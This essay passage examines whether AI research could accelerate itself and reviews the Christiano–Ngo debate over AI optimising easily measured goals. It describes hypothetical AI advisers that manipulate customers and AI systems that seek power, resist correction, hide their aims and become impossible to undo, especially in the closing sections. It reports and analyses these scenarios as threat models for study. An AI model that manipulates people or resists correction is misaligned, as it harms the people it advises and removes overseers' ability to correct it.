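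Forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent track record) gave 8%. In May 2026, Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark and the forecasters could both be right, because such automation might not speed up progress that much.

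### How long each cycle takes

Self-sustaining AI improvement may still be slow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, like the one used for diseases. It is a measure of how strongly improvements feed into further research relative to how quickly progress gets harder. Above 1, a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 it fades. Two companies could have the same number while one completes a cycle in a month and the other takes a year.

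Ord argues that this cycle time, which he calls the generation time, largely determines how an intelligence explosion would unfold. If the first cycle takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of cycles can fit into a year. But if training and testing a new model always takes at least a month, at most twelve can. Ord shows that the generation time must rapidly approach zero for growth to become infinite in a finite time, as it can in some economic models.

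Feedback delay makes the most extreme forecasts less plausible, but growth could still be extremely fast without becoming infinite. If each monthly cycle doubled efficiency, twelve cycles would raise it about 4,000-fold.

### The slow and costly parts of AI research

Training a leading model takes weeks or months and costs far more than a small experiment, so researchers usually test ideas on small models first. This works badly for improvements that help only large ones. Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example:

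capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithm and T is the amount of training computation. Suppose a researcher finds an algorithm twice as good as the old one:

| | Old algorithm (A = 20) | New algorithm (A = 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Small run (T = 10) | 100 | 100 |
| Large run (T = 100) | 2,000 | 4,000 |

In the small run, the discovery looks worthless. Real improvements are less extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. Researchers can try an idea at several sizes and extrapolate, but the trend is then another proxy that they must occasionally check with an expensive run.

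Even with many good ideas, automated researchers might have to wait for chips to test them, because experiments already take most of the computation. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10% of its research computation for the final training of its public models, and the other 90% for experiments and other runs.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking is cheap, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with choices such as the overall design of the network. Suppose these two kinds of work each account for half the cost of producing a given result. If AI makes the easily checked half ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes

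1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8

times as efficient. Even unlimited progress on that half could only double the total. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to improve the half that is hard to check.

Research taste, a sense of which questions are worth pursuing, may be the slowest part of research to score. A poor choice of direction can take a year to show, and even then nobody knows what the abandoned projects would have found. The evidence on how well models choose is mixed. In an Anthropic test, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Si, Yang and Hashimoto found that AI research ideas received high ratings compared with people's, but those ratings covered only the ideas. When models attempted whole projects, Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both taste and execution.

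AI companies are better placed than most to deal with slow results. They probably have detailed records of thousands of their own experiments, including unpublished failures, and could ask a model to predict how each one turned out. They also control the conditions of their experiments, so they can rerun an old one with a single choice changed, whereas a heating firm cannot rerun last year with a different decision. Slow feedback is therefore a weaker obstacle in AI research than in business or policy, although it could still limit how fast the research progresses.

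### From better algorithms to better learners

The loop could also improve AI research and little else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output in the wider economy. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration in algorithmic efficiency doesn't include broad capabilities. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, with breakthroughs in mathematics and computational chemistry but slow progress in messier fields.

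Narrow progress could spread if automated researchers, while trying to raise benchmark scores, discovered a method that learns from very few examples and keeps learning after deployment. The argument depends on such a discovery. The method is possible in principle, since people learn that way, but the same researchers might be good at small, measurable improvements and poor at finding it.

A better learner would still have to wait for results. If current methods needed thirty rounds of annual plans to master a new kind of heating business and a better method needed three, the wait would shrink from thirty years to three. That is still longer than the whole transformation takes in *AI 2027*.

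Whether that matters depends on what it takes to reshape society. A company or government with a large lead in programming, mathematics and chemistry might gain great power over others without knowing how to run a heating firm. But the economics blog Noahpinion argues that machines now match or beat people at most mental tasks and that "the world remains much the same". This suggests that intelligence, whatever kind of feedback produced it, doesn't change society quickly on its own.

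### You get what you measure

AI could also reshape society without any breakthrough in learning. In the "You get what you measure" section of *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) describes what might happen if AI becomes very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure while other goals fall behind. He expects a slow-moving catastrophe in which people gradually lose their influence over the future.

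Suppose a homeowner asks a heating firm's AI adviser whether to replace a ten-year-old boiler. The firm soon learns whether the adviser persuaded the customer, just as a charity soon learns whether a request brought in a donation. It takes several winters of fuel bills and repairs to learn whether the customer decided well, and the answer also depends on how long the old boiler would have lasted. After a year, the adviser could have practised persuasion on a million people, and the developer would still know almost nothing about whether it had helped any of them decide well.

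People also find measurable goals easier to pursue than goals that are hard to measure. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* explains that the argument assumes this difference is much larger for machine learning than for people and their institutions. A good human adviser can learn from a colleague's explanation or by imagining how a customer will fare next winter, whereas a model that learns mainly from scores improves fastest at the tasks that are scored most often.

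Christiano applies the same reasoning to institutions. Companies could get better at manipulating customers and influencing regulators. Investors could pay advisers who make them feel that their money is doing good, and police forces could hide their failures and create a false sense of security. Organisations already pursue a mixture of goals, and in his view those with measurable goals will succeed more often and come to control more resources, even if competition doesn't become fiercer.

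The outcome depends heavily on the size of that advantage. If organisations with measurable goals start with half of all resources and grow by 10% a year while the rest grow by 5%, they will have about 72% after 20 years and 91% after 50. If the difference in growth is only half a percentage point, they will still have less than 60% after 50 years. Christiano does not estimate the difference.

### Does reality punish bad measures?

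Ngo disputes the claim that organisations with measurable goals outcompete others. A firm that maximises its revenue may go bankrupt, and one that maximises this month's renewals may lose its customers next year. Pursuing bad measures helps an organisation mainly when someone else judges it by them, such as a politician who looks only at a few statistics. Even then, Ngo thinks the pressure to pursue them is weak, because politicians regularly ignore economists' advice on how to raise national income.

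Christiano replies that long-term profit and survival are easy to measure too. Firms do well partly because each month's sales and costs count towards the year's profit, and charities with a clear bottom line seem to pursue it better than those without one. So his argument depends more on how easily people can measure a goal than on how soon. The heating firm must wait a year to learn its profit, but it can then find the figure in its accounts, which contain no such figure for whether its customers made good decisions.

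Ngo's objection works well for harm that a firm does to itself, such as the half-price contracts, which would show up in the December accounts. But an adviser that persuades customers to buy boilers they don't need could raise profits for years.

Ngo also doubts that trial and error could teach AI the more elaborate schemes. A system can't easily practise extortion if it learns only months later whether a particular method leads to arrest. It would need a general understanding of the world to succeed, and he thinks developers could train a system like that to pursue goals that are hard to measure. Christiano agrees that the systems would understand what they were doing, but he worries that developers would not understand it and would keep choosing systems by their measured results.

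Ngo and Christiano disagree much less about persuasion. Ngo accepts that people may be very vulnerable to manipulation by AI. Developers can collect plenty of feedback, influencing one person depends little on the rest of the world, and the data stay useful because human psychology changes slowly. These conditions make persuasion an unusually good example for Christiano's argument, so it is a poor guide to how well AI could learn schemes that take months to play out.

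### Is there time to correct mistakes?

Feedback after deployment can still reveal harm later. Researchers could follow the homeowners for five winters, and then a government could restrict the adviser or the firm could retrain it. Ngo expects this correction to be strong because large industries such as finance and health care are already heavily regulated against much smaller dangers. YouTube is a modest precedent. It originally recommended whatever people were most likely to click on, and later changed its system to learn from users' feedback as well.

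Christiano's main reply is that change is accelerating. He thinks it's quite plausible that society won't invest heavily in these problems until 5 to 10 years before an explosion of technological growth. Suppose AI makes 2% of a country's important decisions and its share doubles every year. If studying the harm takes three years and passing a law takes two more, AI will be making 64% of the decisions by the time the law passes.

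This reply depends on rapid change, so it is linked to the argument about AI research. If that research accelerates sharply, slow studies could describe systems that companies have long since replaced. But Narayanan expects adoption to take decades, which would leave time for several long studies and rounds of reform.

### Could AI improve human judgment?

The boiler adviser could also help the homeowner by finding repair records for similar models, estimating fuel bills for both boilers and pointing out what the salesperson left out. Ngo expects AI to help people get information, work together and understand their own habits better. He argues that anyone who predicts a catastrophe must show that the harms exceed these benefits. He adds that critics could have made the same complaint about machines that surpassed human muscle, and people kept control of those.

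Christiano agrees that people might benefit enormously from AI, but he is concerned that human reasoning could lose influence relative to automated reasoning, even while it improves. Until now, human reasoning has been almost the only force that deliberately steers the future. He also rejects the comparison between AI and machines that replaced muscle, because an engine serves any goal equally well, whereas AI may serve measurable goals much better than others.

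Whether he is right is partly an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. Training on quick ratings made models more misleading, while training on hindsight ratings made them better advisers to shoppers. Developers can therefore train AI to help people decide, at least for simple purchases whose results they can look up. A firm might not bother, though, because of the cost of finding out what happened to the homeowner's boiler.

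### What could make the damage permanent

A society that discovers it has been pursuing bad measures can usually change course, so a lasting catastrophe needs another cause. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) proposed several. Short-term incentives could prevent countries from acting together, AI companies could gain control of their regulators, or people could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. People might also depend on AI so much that they lost the skills to manage without it, or the AI systems might resist correction.

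A critic replied that earlier problems were not permanent, and that the damage from AI would be permanent only if AI resisted attempts to fix it. The critic argued that depending on AI is harmless in the long run if people can still find and fix its faults. Christiano largely accepted this in a later exchange. He said that in the catastrophic versions of his scenario, AI systems seek power against people's wishes. Without that, AI's weakness at problems without quick feedback, such as improving government, would be a missed opportunity, comparable to the failures of the education system.

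That narrows the original claim considerably. AI that is good only at quickly measured goals could still reshape advertising, politics and policing, and do a great deal of harm. To take control permanently, it would probably also have to plan ahead, hide its aims and defend its position. Training on quick scores might or might not produce those abilities.

Christiano still thought that reversing course could become impossible. On AXRP in December 2021, he described a point at which AI systems together would be much more powerful than people. People would have no alternative to relying on these systems, which could stop anyone who tried to undo the change. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said that the most likely dangers involve a world in which very few people understand the most important fields. In a discussion of the 2019 essay, he said his median expectation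 was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he never presented any of these scenarios as the most likely future.

### The odds that slow results are too expensive

Much of this disagreement depends on whether developers can feasibly train on long-term results. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that they can't at close to 50%. He expected developers to try any method that might produce good behaviour over long periods, and he thought many such methods were plausible.

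AI could serve people poorly whether or not developers can afford to use slow results. If slow results prove too expensive, developers will rely on quick ones, and the boiler adviser's selling will improve faster than its advice. If developers can afford slow results, they will probably start with those that firms already record, such as yearly profit. The adviser would then learn not to lose next year's customers, but might still sell them boilers they don't need.

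In his later remarks, Christiano discusses how people might lose control but does not update those odds. Since 2021, training on real outcomes has become easy in some settings, but Cursor gets its results within hours, and Turtel and colleagues used company events that had already happened when the training began. Neither developer had to train an agent on outcomes that appeared a year after the agent's own decisions.
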